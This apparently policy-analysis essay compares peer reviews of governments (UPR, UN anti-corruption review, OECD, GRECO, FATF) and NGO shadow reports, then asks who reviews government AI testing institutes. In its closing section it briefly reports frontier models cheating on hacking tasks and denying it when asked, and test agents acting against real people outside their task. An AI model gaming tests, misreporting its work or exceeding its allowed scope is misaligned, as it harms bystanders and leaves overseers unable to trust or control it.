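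A reader could check who appoints an organisation's leaders and whether it has ever criticised the government on anything important. Identical paragraphs in submissions from supposedly separate groups are a warning sign, and so is unusual access. For example, a group that reports on conditions in a prison that has turned away every other visitor should explain how it got in.

McMahon thought the problem was limited, because these groups don't exist everywhere and states had by then made a total of 27,000 recommendations. That is probably right for the UPR as a whole, but the absence of such reports from Norway's summary doesn't help prisoners in Venezuela, whose summary includes them.

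The 2022 study of stakeholder summaries found that the office prefers accredited organisations. This preference may filter out some mass submissions, but it also disadvantages small independent groups. Accreditation is poor evidence of independence, because governments decide who receives it and some try to withhold it from their critics. Asking contributors to state who funds them and who appoints their board would be fairer, though a government that wanted to hide its role could arrange for misleading answers.

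In corruption reviews, a government rarely needs to create an NGO, since it can simply invite the ones it likes.

### What independent NGOs leave out

An NGO that no government controls can still mislead reviewers about which problems matter most in a country, even if every fact it reports is accurate. The need to keep members, satisfy donors and attract press coverage can influence which problems it reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a jailed blogger than a badly run land registry.

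McMahon's regional figures hint at this. Compared with UPR recommendations in general, those matching NGO requests went less often to Asian governments and more often to governments in Eastern Europe and the West. Asian governments probably didn't have better human rights records. NGOs may find it easier and safer to organise in Europe, or groups there may write requests that diplomats find easier to use. Either way, how much NGO criticism a country attracts is a poor measure of its record.

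Some NGOs also take sides in conflicts. Two of the Armenian groups that Azerbaijan tried to exclude in 2023 had campaigned against it over Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory the two countries had fought over. One of them, the Freedom of Information Center, had called Azerbaijan's government a "dictatorial regime" and asked for sanctions. That was no reason to exclude it from an anti-corruption conference. But a reader might want a second source for its claims about Azerbaijan and have less reason to doubt its account of public records in Armenia.

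How an NGO gathers evidence can matter more than its opinions. Suppose a legal clinic for victims of police violence interviews 60 of its clients and 45 describe beatings. That share may be accurate for the clinic's clients but far too high for everyone held in the country's police stations. If the clinic explains in its report how it found the 60 people, a reviewer can use the figure as evidence that beatings happen and how, and ask the government for figures on other detainees. If the clinic writes only that "75 per cent of detainees" were beaten, the government can discredit the whole report by pointing out the mistake.

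Publishing methods and sources, as far as witnesses' safety allows, is the most useful safeguard against slant. Readers can also compare competing reports. In the UPR, they can check whether a women's group, a bar association and a trade union describe the police in similar terms. Agreement is weaker evidence if the groups all relied on the same interviews or have the same donor. Readers can find subjects that every NGO neglected by looking for problems that appear in the UN compilation but in none of the submissions.

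Corruption reviews offer fewer reports to compare. A country with a parallel report often has only one, so that report's choice of topics goes unchallenged unless the government publishes its own full report.

### Who pays

Money determines which countries get a parallel report. The UNCAC Coalition gave this breakdown of the reports it had supported by November 2025.

| Region | Published | In progress |
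| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 0 |
| Europe | 8 | 0 |
| South-West Asia and Northern Africa | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 4 |

These reports cover at most about a quarter of the convention's parties. The coalition says "almost no donor funding is available" for such reports in developed countries. This probably has more to do with how aid budgets work than with any view about where corruption is worst. A development agency can pay a Kenyan NGO to examine Kenya's procurement, but it usually has no budget for examining its own country's banks.

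The gap matters because, as the coalition points out, developed countries often host the people and firms that help corrupt officials elsewhere. For example, a minister in an aid-receiving country might take a bribe to approve an overpriced road, then use the money to buy a flat in a European capital through a shell company. A donor may fund a report on the ministry, but there may be no funding for one on the lawyer who set up the company or the authority that never asked who owned it. Reviewers of the European country would then have only its government's account of how well it stops such purchases. British NGOs filled this gap by answering the checklist jointly, but they already had an anti-corruption network to do the work.

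Aid cuts now threaten the reports in poorer countries too. In the Doha statement, more than 60 organisations said that funding cuts had "drastically curtailed" the ability of many groups to work on the convention. Gilfillan and Yakir (2026) also describe "dramatic funding cuts for anti-corruption work" in *Main takeaways from CoSP11 resolutions and how civil society can follow-up*, but neither source gives figures.

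The effect of the funding cuts on parallel reports is hard to see so far. The coalition lists six published in 2025, on Cameroon, Guatemala, Iraq, Kenya, Rwanda and Sri Lanka, but the groups that wrote them may have secured the money before the cuts. Only four more were in progress that November, which could mean that funding was running out or just that the review cycle was near its end. The first reviews of the new phase will be a better test, because groups will need money for research on subjects that few existing parallel reports cover.

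If there isn't enough money for shadow reports on every country, donors will have to choose. In 2022 U4 suggested funding them where the official report may be incomplete or where the public won't be able to read it in full. That would be a better rule than eligibility for aid, and it would include some rich countries. Donors could apply it fairly cheaply by checking which governments published their last full report and which groups those governments let the reviewers meet.

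## Review rules that give outside reports more weight

Even an NGO with enough money, good evidence and no government interference depends on the review's rules for its report to carry weight. In some reviews the examiners have to meet NGOs, and in others they may never learn that an NGO's report exists. The UPR and the corruption convention review differ on this, but they also differ in subject and in who does the reviewing. Other reviews of corruption and money laundering are a better comparison for the corruption convention review because they cover similar problems under different rules.

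The review under the Inter-American Convention against Corruption (the "Americas review") covers more than 30 countries. The treaty behind the OECD's Working Group on Bribery has 46 parties (OECD 2026). The Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) has about 50 members. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and with its regional bodies reviews more than 200 countries and territories. The Open Government Partnership uses independent experts instead of peer review to assess whether governments have carried out the reform plans they wrote with NGOs.

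The UNCAC Coalition's *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* (2022) compares the rules of all five reviews as of October 2022. The coalition was campaigning to make the corruption convention's review more open, but the paper also lists some of the other reviews' faults.

| Review | Right to submit | Meeting with reviewers | Answer to submissions | Who controls the text | Publication | Follow-up |
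| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americas | Yes, on the government's questionnaire | Yes, if there is a visit | None, but submissions go online | Committee of government experts | Full report | Later rounds check earlier recommendations |
| OECD bribery group | Yes, after a public call | Yes | None, but report covers NGO involvement | All members except the state under review | Full report, always | Progress reports, missions, repeat reviews |
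| GRECO | Yes | Yes | None, but report lists contributors | Plenary; state under review has no vote | With government's consent, usually given | Government reports after 18 months |
| FATF | Yes, two months before the visit | Yes | None | Assessors, unless plenary overrules them | Full report | Progress report after three years, reassessment after five |
| Open Government Partnership | NGOs help write the plan | Through comments on the draft | NGOs see the draft report | Independent experts | Documents largely public | Experts check whether the government kept its commitments |
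| UPR | Yes | NGOs arrange their own with delegations | Government answers recommendations only | Each state words its own recommendations | Session and report | Next review; optional mid-term report |
| Corruption convention | No guaranteed route | Government decides | None | State under review must agree | Summary; full report optional | Voluntary |

The last row describes the 2009 terms, and Resolution 11/2 still leaves most of these choices to the government.

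### Getting evidence to the reviewers

In the Americas review, a committee of government experts picks a theme for each round and drafts a questionnaire. The committee then opens the draft to public comment, according to the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre. The government's and the NGOs' answers to the final version both go online. If the reviewers visit the country, they meet the NGOs that sent submissions, along with others. NGOs can also present recommendations to the committee before its plenary discusses their country.

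When a government and an NGO answer the same questions, a reviewer can quickly see where they disagree and what to ask about. For example, if asked how many asset declarations the authorities checked last year, the government might write that they checked all of them, while an NGO might write that it could find no record of any checks. However, an NGO with evidence on a subject outside the questionnaire has no obvious place to put it, unless it got the subject added at the draft stage.

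NGOs can't use a right to submit if they don't know that a review is happening. U4 asked 37 NGO representatives about the main barriers to taking part in the corruption convention review. Of these, 62 per cent said that NGOs were unaware of the review, and 51 per cent said there were few official opportunities to take part. Only 16 per cent said they could easily find out when the reviewers would visit. Review bodies can address this at very little cost. The OECD group typically publishes a call for written submissions at the start of an evaluation and invites interested NGOs and companies to meet the examiners. FATF posts a calendar of planned visits, so NGOs can work out when their submissions are due.

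The OECD group's process is compulsory for every party and includes meetings with civil society, according to the OECD (2024). A government therefore can't prevent NGOs as a whole from meeting the examiners, although it can in the corruption convention review. The UNCAC Coalition's *Guide to Transparency and Participation in the Implementation Review Mechanism* recommends private meetings, but a compulsory meeting isn't necessarily private.

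When U4 asked about the biggest weaknesses of the corruption convention review, 46 per cent of respondents named governments' failure to invite critical NGOs, and only 11 per cent named the presence of officials at the meeting. The second figure probably understates the problem, since people who weren't invited couldn't know who was in the room. Still, critical groups have to be invited before a private meeting can help them, so an open call for participants does more for them than a promise of privacy.

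NGOs' evidence also counts for more when reviewers look beyond the text of the law. FATF's assessors judge whether a country's measures work, and use the visit mainly to look for evidence of this. An NGO that has traced the owners of 30 suspicious companies and found that the authorities investigated none of them can give the assessors evidence they need. The OECD group similarly looks at whether countries investigate and prosecute companies that pay bribes abroad.

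### Whether anyone answers

FATF tells NGOs not to expect feedback on whether or how its assessors used their submissions, and its reports don't make clear who contributed or whom the assessors met. As in the corruption convention review, an NGO may never learn whether its evidence was used.

Reports in the Americas review have an annex listing the meetings, their agendas and the organisations that took part. GRECO's reports list the groups consulted and any written submissions. These lists let outsiders check whether the reviewers heard from the main critics, but not how the reviewers judged the criticism. The Americas review also publishes the submissions, so anyone can at least compare them with the final report.

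The Open Government Partnership comes closer to giving an answer, because NGOs can comment on the experts' draft. If the draft says that a government has set up a register of company owners, an NGO can point out before the text is final that the register is empty. Using independent experts also removes the worry that reviewers will go easy on a country that may soon review them. But the experts assess commitments that the government agreed to make, so a government can avoid scrutiny of its police by making no promises about them.

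A government can also involve outsiders earlier, by having them draft its national report. Ghana did this in the African Peer Review Mechanism, which reviews how African countries are governed, by putting experts from independent research institutions in charge of the drafting. Carraro and Jongen note that participants considered the result highly objective. This depended on Ghana's government choosing to give up control, which governments with the most to hide are the least likely to do.

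The coalition doesn't describe any of these reviews as requiring reviewers to answer outside submissions. A light version of this requirement could have each NGO mark its five most important claims, and have the reviewers say in an annex whether they had confirmed, rejected or not examined each one, with a sentence of explanation. This would add some work, and Carraro and Jongen report that countries in several reviews already tend to supply incomplete or late information, partly because they are tired of being monitored. But the reviewers and the secretariat could write most of the annex without asking the government for anything more.

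### Who controls the text

In both the OECD group and FATF, the state under review can't block the report alone, but its allies have more power to help it in the OECD group. Every other member present has to agree to an OECD group report, so a single friendly government can, on paper, hold up a criticism. In FATF, the assessors' conclusions stand unless every member of the plenary except the state under review agrees to overrule them, so a single government that supports a criticism can keep it in the report.

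Suppose an NGO finds that foreign courts have fined three of its country's companies for bribery and that prosecutors at home have never opened a case against them. If the NGO convinces the OECD group's examiners, they can put this finding in the draft, but one ally of the government under review may still insist on softer wording. Under FATF's rule, the ally would need the support of every other member to change the assessors' conclusion. Under the corruption convention, the government under review could refuse to accept the sentence without the help of an ally. NGOs can't attend FATF's plenary or the OECD group's closed discussions, so they can't see who defended the sentence or who wanted it changed.

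GRECO's plenary also decides on reports without the vote of the state under review, but GRECO needs that state's consent to publish the full text. Almost all governments consent, because publication has become established practice. Copying the consent rule would be risky in a body without that practice, as the corruption convention review shows.

### Coming back to check

GRECO gives governments 18 months to report on what they have done to follow its recommendations. Its experts then judge whether the government has carried out each one fully, partly or not at all, and re-examine unfinished ones within another 18 months. This gives an NGO a deadline for sending new evidence and a short list of measures to check.

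The Americas review also returns to earlier recommendations, but much more slowly. Its sixth round, which began in 2020, follows up on recommendations from the third, which began in 2008. By then, the officials who accepted a recommendation may have retired, and the NGO that proposed it may have closed.

The OECD group has the widest range of responses to inaction. The coalition counts 12, including extra progress reports, a high-level mission to the country and a bar on moving to the next phase of reviews. The OECD's *Phase 4 Monitoring Guide* (2019) has separate procedures for repeat evaluations and for countries that still fail to carry out the treaty. FATF can place a country under increased monitoring or on what outsiders call its blacklist. In February 2020, 18 countries were under increased monitoring and two were on the blacklist. Carraro and Jongen write that most commentators think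 blacklists quickly produce new laws, but some doubt that blacklists lead governments to enforce those laws.

### What officials say about pressure

If these rules matter, people who take part in the reviews should notice the difference. For *The authority of peer reviews among states* (2018), Jongen surveyed national experts, diplomats and secretariat staff involved in the OECD group, GRECO and the corruption convention review from July to December 2015. Of the 558 people sampled, 272 responded, and Jongen also interviewed 45 officials.

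The table gives respondents' average ratings, from 1 to 4, of what each review could do. A higher score is better in every row, so a high score for freedom from political bias means that officials saw little bias.

| | OECD bribery group | GRECO | Corruption convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puts pressure on states from other states | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Puts public pressure on states | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
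| Gives an accurate overview of performance | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Is free from political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| Leads to mutual learning | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| Identifies needs for technical assistance | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.85 |

The differences in pressure are clear but not enormous. Which review an official was rating accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in answers on pressure from other states, 10 per cent on public pressure, and only 5 per cent on accuracy.

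Jongen used the interviews to explain the scores. The OECD group and GRECO discuss each country's report in plenary, where delegates can question each other directly. The corruption convention review has no such discussion, and one delegate described the meetings of its oversight group as "just countries reading out statements". The OECD group and GRECO also require country visits and check later on progress. A UN official told Jongen that staff in the corruption convention review are "at the mercy of the state party under review" for information.

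Delegates also suspected that governments rewrote their own reports under the corruption convention. Jongen points out that this suspicion damages the review's authority whether or not it is justified. An NGO whose government has done well can use this argument, because readers have less reason to believe a good report if the government could have vetoed a bad one.

The size of the reviews doesn't seem to explain the scores. Jongen expected delegates to trust each other more in the two smaller reviews, but trust was about the same in all three. Who attends may matter more. The corruption convention's plenary sessions include more diplomats, and interviewees said these diplomats often know too little about corruption to ask critical questions.

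The OECD group did less well on bias. Several delegates admitted being lenient with neighbours or with countries whose legal systems resemble their own. A recommendation to one country also becomes a standard for the next, so delegates have a reason to oppose one that their own country would not meet. But delegates whose country has already received a tough recommendation want everyone else to get it too. GRECO works in much the same way but had the best score, so the plenary rules can't be the whole explanation. Jongen's interviewees pointed to the influence of the United States, which had the resources to send large delegations and prepare thoroughly, and which enforced the treaty more actively than any other country. Some disliked its dominance, but others credited it with putting pressure on countries that lagged behind.

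That source of pressure may be disappearing. Bonucci and Daniel (2026) write in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* that the system had always rested on the assumption that one country would set the pace, and that this assumption no longer holds. If so, scores from 2015 may overstate the pressure the same rules produce today.

The three reviews also differ in many ways at once. Jongen's interviews suggest that the plenary, the veto rule, the compulsory visits and the follow-up all contribute, but the survey can't show how much each adds. Some delegates also judged the corruption convention review by the standards of the other two. Western European officials, many of whom had experience of all three, gave it 2.50 for mutual learning, while African officials gave it 3.20. The survey didn't cover NGOs, so the scores don't show how much any review used their evidence.

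A broader comparison suggests that the rules aren't enough without willing participants. For *Fears of peers?*, Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen surveyed and interviewed people in five peer reviews. According to FASoS's summary, *Open access article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'*, they found that differences in the level of pressure were best explained by institutional factors and whether participants accepted being put under pressure. The subject of the review, the organisation running it and the participants' expertise didn't explain the differences.

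These two explanations are hard to separate because governments that accept pressure are more willing to agree to strict rules. In Jongen's interviews, several delegates from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region defended the state's control over its own report under the corruption convention. They argued that this control makes governments more inclined to act on the recommendations, and that fewer states would join a stricter review. An OECD-style rule imposed on reluctant members might therefore achieve less than it does at the OECD, or drive some of them away.

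### Closed debates and published reports

Opening a review to outsiders could also make it worse. A prosecutor might admit to foreign colleagues in private that her office doesn't have the staff to investigate the country's largest exporter, and they might tell her how they handled the same problem. If the session were webcast, her minister could be watching, and she would be more likely to read out a list of new laws. Her colleagues might also tone down their questions to avoid a diplomatic row.

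In *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed*, Carraro and Jongen (2018) used a survey and 43 interviews to study transparency in the UPR and the corruption convention review. Transparency increased the pressure that participants perceived but made it harder for states to learn from each other. It also didn't seem to ensure that states received equal treatment. This last finding counts against an argument often made for openness, that reviewers would be too embarrassed to favour their friends in public. Friendly governments still go easy on each other in the UPR, even though its sessions are webcast.

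Publication alone does not seem to stop officials from speaking frankly in a review, judging by how much they report learning from it. In Jongen's survey, the OECD group, which keeps its debates closed but publishes every report, scored 2.94 for learning. The corruption convention review, where governments can keep the full report secret, scored 2.91, and GRECO, which publishes nearly all its reports, scored 2.97. Officials also considered the reports of the OECD group and GRECO more accurate than those of the convention review.

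This suggests that a review can publish its conclusions without losing much candour. It doesn't show what would happen if the debates were open, because all three reviews hold them behind closed doors. Officials may also be careful about what they tell examiners who will write a public report, even if they speak freely in the plenary afterwards. Closed doors evidently don't stop delegates from protecting friendly governments, since the OECD group had the worst score for political bias.

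The main drawback of a closed debate for an NGO is that it can't find out who removed a criticism. The World Trade Organization's reviews of members' trade policies offer a possible compromise, since the WTO puts the minutes of all its meetings online. Delegates can talk without an audience in the room, but outsiders can later read what was said. Delegates may be more guarded if they know the minutes will be published, so a delay of a year or two might be sensible when the subject is an unfinished criminal investigation.

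### The rules the evidence favours

Removing the government's veto over its own report is the change best supported by evidence. Officials who have worked under both systems generally prefer having no veto, and the reviews without one score higher in surveys for accuracy and pressure. This evidence is moderate at best, because it rests on perceptions of three reviews that also differ in other ways. FATF's rule, under which the assessors' findings stand unless nearly everyone objects, should protect an NGO's evidence better than the OECD group's rule, but none of these surveys compares the two.

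The case for publishing full reports is about as strong. Outsiders need them to see what the reviewers left out, and Jongen's survey shows no sign that publication reduces learning. Opening the debates is harder to justify, because the UPR's open debates have not ended leniency and participants say transparency has a drawback.

The interviews also support deadlines for follow-up. Delegates said that they worked towards the date when they had to report back to the OECD group, and that nothing comparable happened under the corruption convention. There is also some evidence that companies changed their behaviour. Carraro and Jongen cite a 2018 study by Jensen and Malesky, who ran survey experiments with foreign companies in Vietnam. After the OECD group began its third phase of reviews in 2010, companies from treaty countries became less likely to pay bribes when entering the market, but only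 if their home countries enforced the treaty at least minimally. Companies from outside the treaty seem to have paid more.

Even the strictest review has limited power over governments that don't want to act. In 2018, Transparency International found that only seven of the 44 countries then in the treaty were actively enforcing it, and that 22 did little or nothing. *Peer reviews* (Conzelmann, 2023) suggests that critics who point to such limited results may overlook indirect effects. But an NGO that wants companies prosecuted would still find these results poor.

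The evidence for giving NGOs a right to submit evidence and meet the reviewers is mostly about the quality of the review, not its results. Carraro and Jongen found that participants considered reviews with outside contributions fairer and better informed. They also mention cases in which NGOs in Latin America used recommendations from the Americas review to campaign for reforms. No study compares what happened to similar NGO evidence under different access rules.

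None of these reviews seems to have tried a duty to answer submissions, so there is no direct evidence for one. The OECD group could try it in its next phase, which it began designing in 2026. It invited NGOs, academics and companies to a consultation that June, which gave groups that want written answers to their evidence at least one chance to ask for them.

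## Who reviews government AI institutes now

There are no rules like these for AI institutes, because governments do not appear to review one another's institutes. The institutes have an international network, and some of them run tests together. But they examine AI models and testing methods, and no member is responsible for judging another member's work. Legislators, journalists and a few research bodies provide the limited outside scrutiny that exists, mostly after something has gone wrong.

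### The British and American institutes

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and studies ways to reduce the risks. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister. It is not a regulator, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers advice on good practice and states that the institute does not want to impose requirements on them.

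*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This may well be right, but it comes from the department's annual report, so it is the department's account of its own work, like an entry in a government's self-assessment checklist.

The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from 2025, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It develops tests and standards, but its mandate is also partly diplomatic, since NIST lists among the institute's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American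 technologies by foreign governments".

Its leadership has been unstable. The administration reportedly pushed out one director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, took over in April 2026 and had resigned by 20 July. NIST's director then became acting head (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

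### Access by consent

Neither institute can force a company to hand over an unreleased model. The UK institute relies on developers' goodwill. The US institute has agreements with them, most recently with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover testing before release, including on versions without their usual safeguards and in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic signed earlier agreements in 2024, which the US institute has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies, but doesn't require them, to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

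The UK institute's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with it until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted an official who gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted two times in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

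The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access.

Suppose governments did review one another's institutes, and the UK was examining the American one that month. If British reviewers wrote that the US institute documented its tests badly, they would be criticising a government that had just cut off their own institute's supply of models. A state that goes easy on another in a corruption review may be hoping for the same treatment years later, but an AI institute that annoyed another government could lose something it needs within days.

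A second reason for caution is that the institutes want access to models from the same few developers. If a reviewer reported that another institute had been too soft on a company, the company might take offence and could legally stop sharing models with the reviewer's institute. Reviewers could see this risk without any government or company making a threat.

### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing government AI institutes have to a body of peers. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts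 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

According to the AI Security Institute, the network has since concentrated on how to test AI. In July 2026 it met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference, with companies and civil society organisations present. It also completed its first guidance document, for outside evaluators. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out what a model can really do, and keep proper logs. The guidance doesn't set up any check on whether the institutes follow it themselves.

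Joint tests are closer to a review. In the first, in late 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models. Later exercises involved more members and tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. NIST also lists a joint exercise by the UK and US institutes among its recent work. When several institutes run the same test on the same model, a large gap between their results means that at least one has made a mistake or set the test up differently. Chemistry laboratories similarly check each other's accuracy by measuring identical samples.

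But institutes in a joint test know that colleagues will compare their results, so the test doesn't show how an institute works alone on a confidential model, a week before release, when the developer disputes a finding. A joint test can also miss errors that the institutes share. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software. If a fault in Inspect made it record a crashed run as a refusal by the model, every institute using it could report the same inflated refusal rate, which would make the model look safer than it is.

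The members aren't equals either. Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes, and those countries might hesitate to give it a bad report. The US institute has a national agenda in the network. NIST (2026) wrote in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, as well as for sound measurement. Diplomats in Geneva also advocate for their countries, but unlike the institute's staff, they don't present themselves as measurement scientists.

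### What the institutes publish

The UK institute publishes a good deal of research. In July 2026 it reported that all five advanced models it tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). It has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and has since shrunk to between 4 and 7 months for two recent Chinese models.

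Outsiders see much less of the confidential tests before release. The institute's first published results, in May 2024, identified the five models by colour instead of name. There are good reasons for some secrecy. In a post for the network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would still hold back details of chemical, biological and hacking tests that could help attackers or leak into a model's training data. But an outsider can't tell whether a test was withheld for safety or because it went badly.

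The UK institute has also reported a serious failure of its own. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents with internet access in one of its hacking tests had "taken sustained action" against real people outside the task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and rethought how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, another part of the British government, helped.

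This account was more candid than anything a government must publish in a corruption review. But the same institute caused the incident, described it, chose the remedy and announced that the remedy was good enough to restart. An independent engineer might have agreed on every point or asked for a longer pause.

The US institute has faced tighter limits. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports of its model reviews while the White House implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The pause either had exceptions or didn't last, because the institute later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and a write-up of that model's successor, released in August.

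The public knows less about the testing of American models. In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests of the models' hacking abilities, but an official didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). More than a month later, the White House still hadn't released the testing framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

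Politics may explain part of this difference, but so does access. The developers of these Chinese models publish the weights, so neither the US institute nor outsiders need anyone's consent to test the models or write about them. A university group that doubted the institute's findings on GLM-5.2 could download the model and repeat the tests, if the institute had described them well enough, but it could not do this with an unreleased American model.

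### Legislators, auditors and advisers

Legislators have asked questions about both institutes. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not given the UK institute access to their unreleased models, and wanted the government to name any developer that refused access.

In Washington, complaints have mostly concerned the White House's treatment of the institute. In June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the institute had been told to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to let it publish (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to justify three reported actions: removing two directors, removing documents about the institute's agreements with companies, and blocking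 its reports (Khanna, 2026).

These letters are fire-alarm oversight in the sense McCubbins and Schwartz described. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's article of 9 June, so unnamed sources and a newspaper raised the alarm. Both letters also defend the institute against its political superiors more than they check its work. Budd praises its experts as trusted by the leading companies. Such support helps an institute under pressure, but it doesn't establish whether a particular test was sound.

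National auditors could go further. Britain's National Audit Office can examine whether a government department spends its money well, and the Government Accountability Office does similar work for the US Congress. Neither seems to have published a study devoted to its country's AI institute. An audit could readily establish how many models an institute had tested, how late in a model's development it got access, and what the work cost. The auditors would have to bring in specialists to judge whether a test would catch a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and many of those specialists have worked for an institute or a developer.

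Advisory boards have the expertise to review an institute, but their job is to advise it. The taskforce that became the UK institute had an outside board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later led safety work at the US institute. Such a board can privately warn an institute that it is making a mistake, but it doesn't normally publish its assessment. A member who moves to a sister institute is also poorly placed to judge the first one harshly.

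### An early outside critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI policy, published *Under the radar?*, an early critique of this kind of testing, in 2024. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew wrote it after reviewing research on evaluations and interviewing 16 experts, including people at AI companies. They found the tests useful but limited. Developers can tune a model to do well on a known test, or train it on the questions by accident, and a good result in the laboratory doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in a hospital or a school.

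In a related essay, *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that voluntary access gave companies too much influence over what the UK AI institute could examine, and that the UK body needed legal powers.

For a while the government seemed to agree. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised legislation to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Two years later it is still a directorate of the department and still cannot compel access. The September dispute showed that the Ada Lovelace Institute had identified a real weakness.

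The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique was probably as good as many shadow reports, but no review was under way that could use it. Ministers had no duty to answer it, no other government was due to question them about it, and there was no fixed date for returning to the subject. The critique relied on published research and interviews rather than the government institute's own records, so it was better suited to judging the institute's powers and methods than its individual tests.

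### Who could write a shadow report

Many organisations now test AI models or grade AI companies, but few have reviewed the institutes. The last column of this table is based on the organisations' best-known published work.

| Type of group | Examples | Usual subject | Assessed an institute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic groups | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Models and how much companies disclose | No, only companies |
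| Evaluation nonprofits | METR, Transluce, SecureBio | Dangerous abilities and companies' safeguards | No, only companies |
| Policy institutes | Ada Lovelace Institute, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Law and government policy | Yes, on powers and methods |
| Company scorecards | Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings | Companies' safety practices | No, only companies |
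| Commercial testers | Artificial Analysis, Vals AI | Models' performance and cost | No, only companies' models |

Policy institutes have come closest to reviewing government AI institutes. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and collected common criticisms of them. The paper described a new kind of organisation and didn't try to rate how well each one performed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) examined the US testing order. It argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith", and the same objection could apply to a government's unpublished test results.

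The evaluation nonprofits have the technical skill that policy institutes often lack, but their recent campaigning has focused on companies. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several AI companies had just called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices, and the signatories wanted those evaluators to control what they publish, have the same access as senior staff, and be safe from retaliation. They asked nothing of governments' own testers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published six days later, is also about how to make evaluators' access to companies produce useful results.

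The focus on companies makes sense, since they build the models and an institute's mistake matters mainly if it leaves a company's mistake uncorrected. But embedded evaluators could also learn a lot about the institutes. If one of them tested a model that the UK institute had also tested, and found a serious flaw the institute had missed, it would have the kind of evidence that a reviewing government lacks. Whether it could publish that evidence would depend on its contract with the company.

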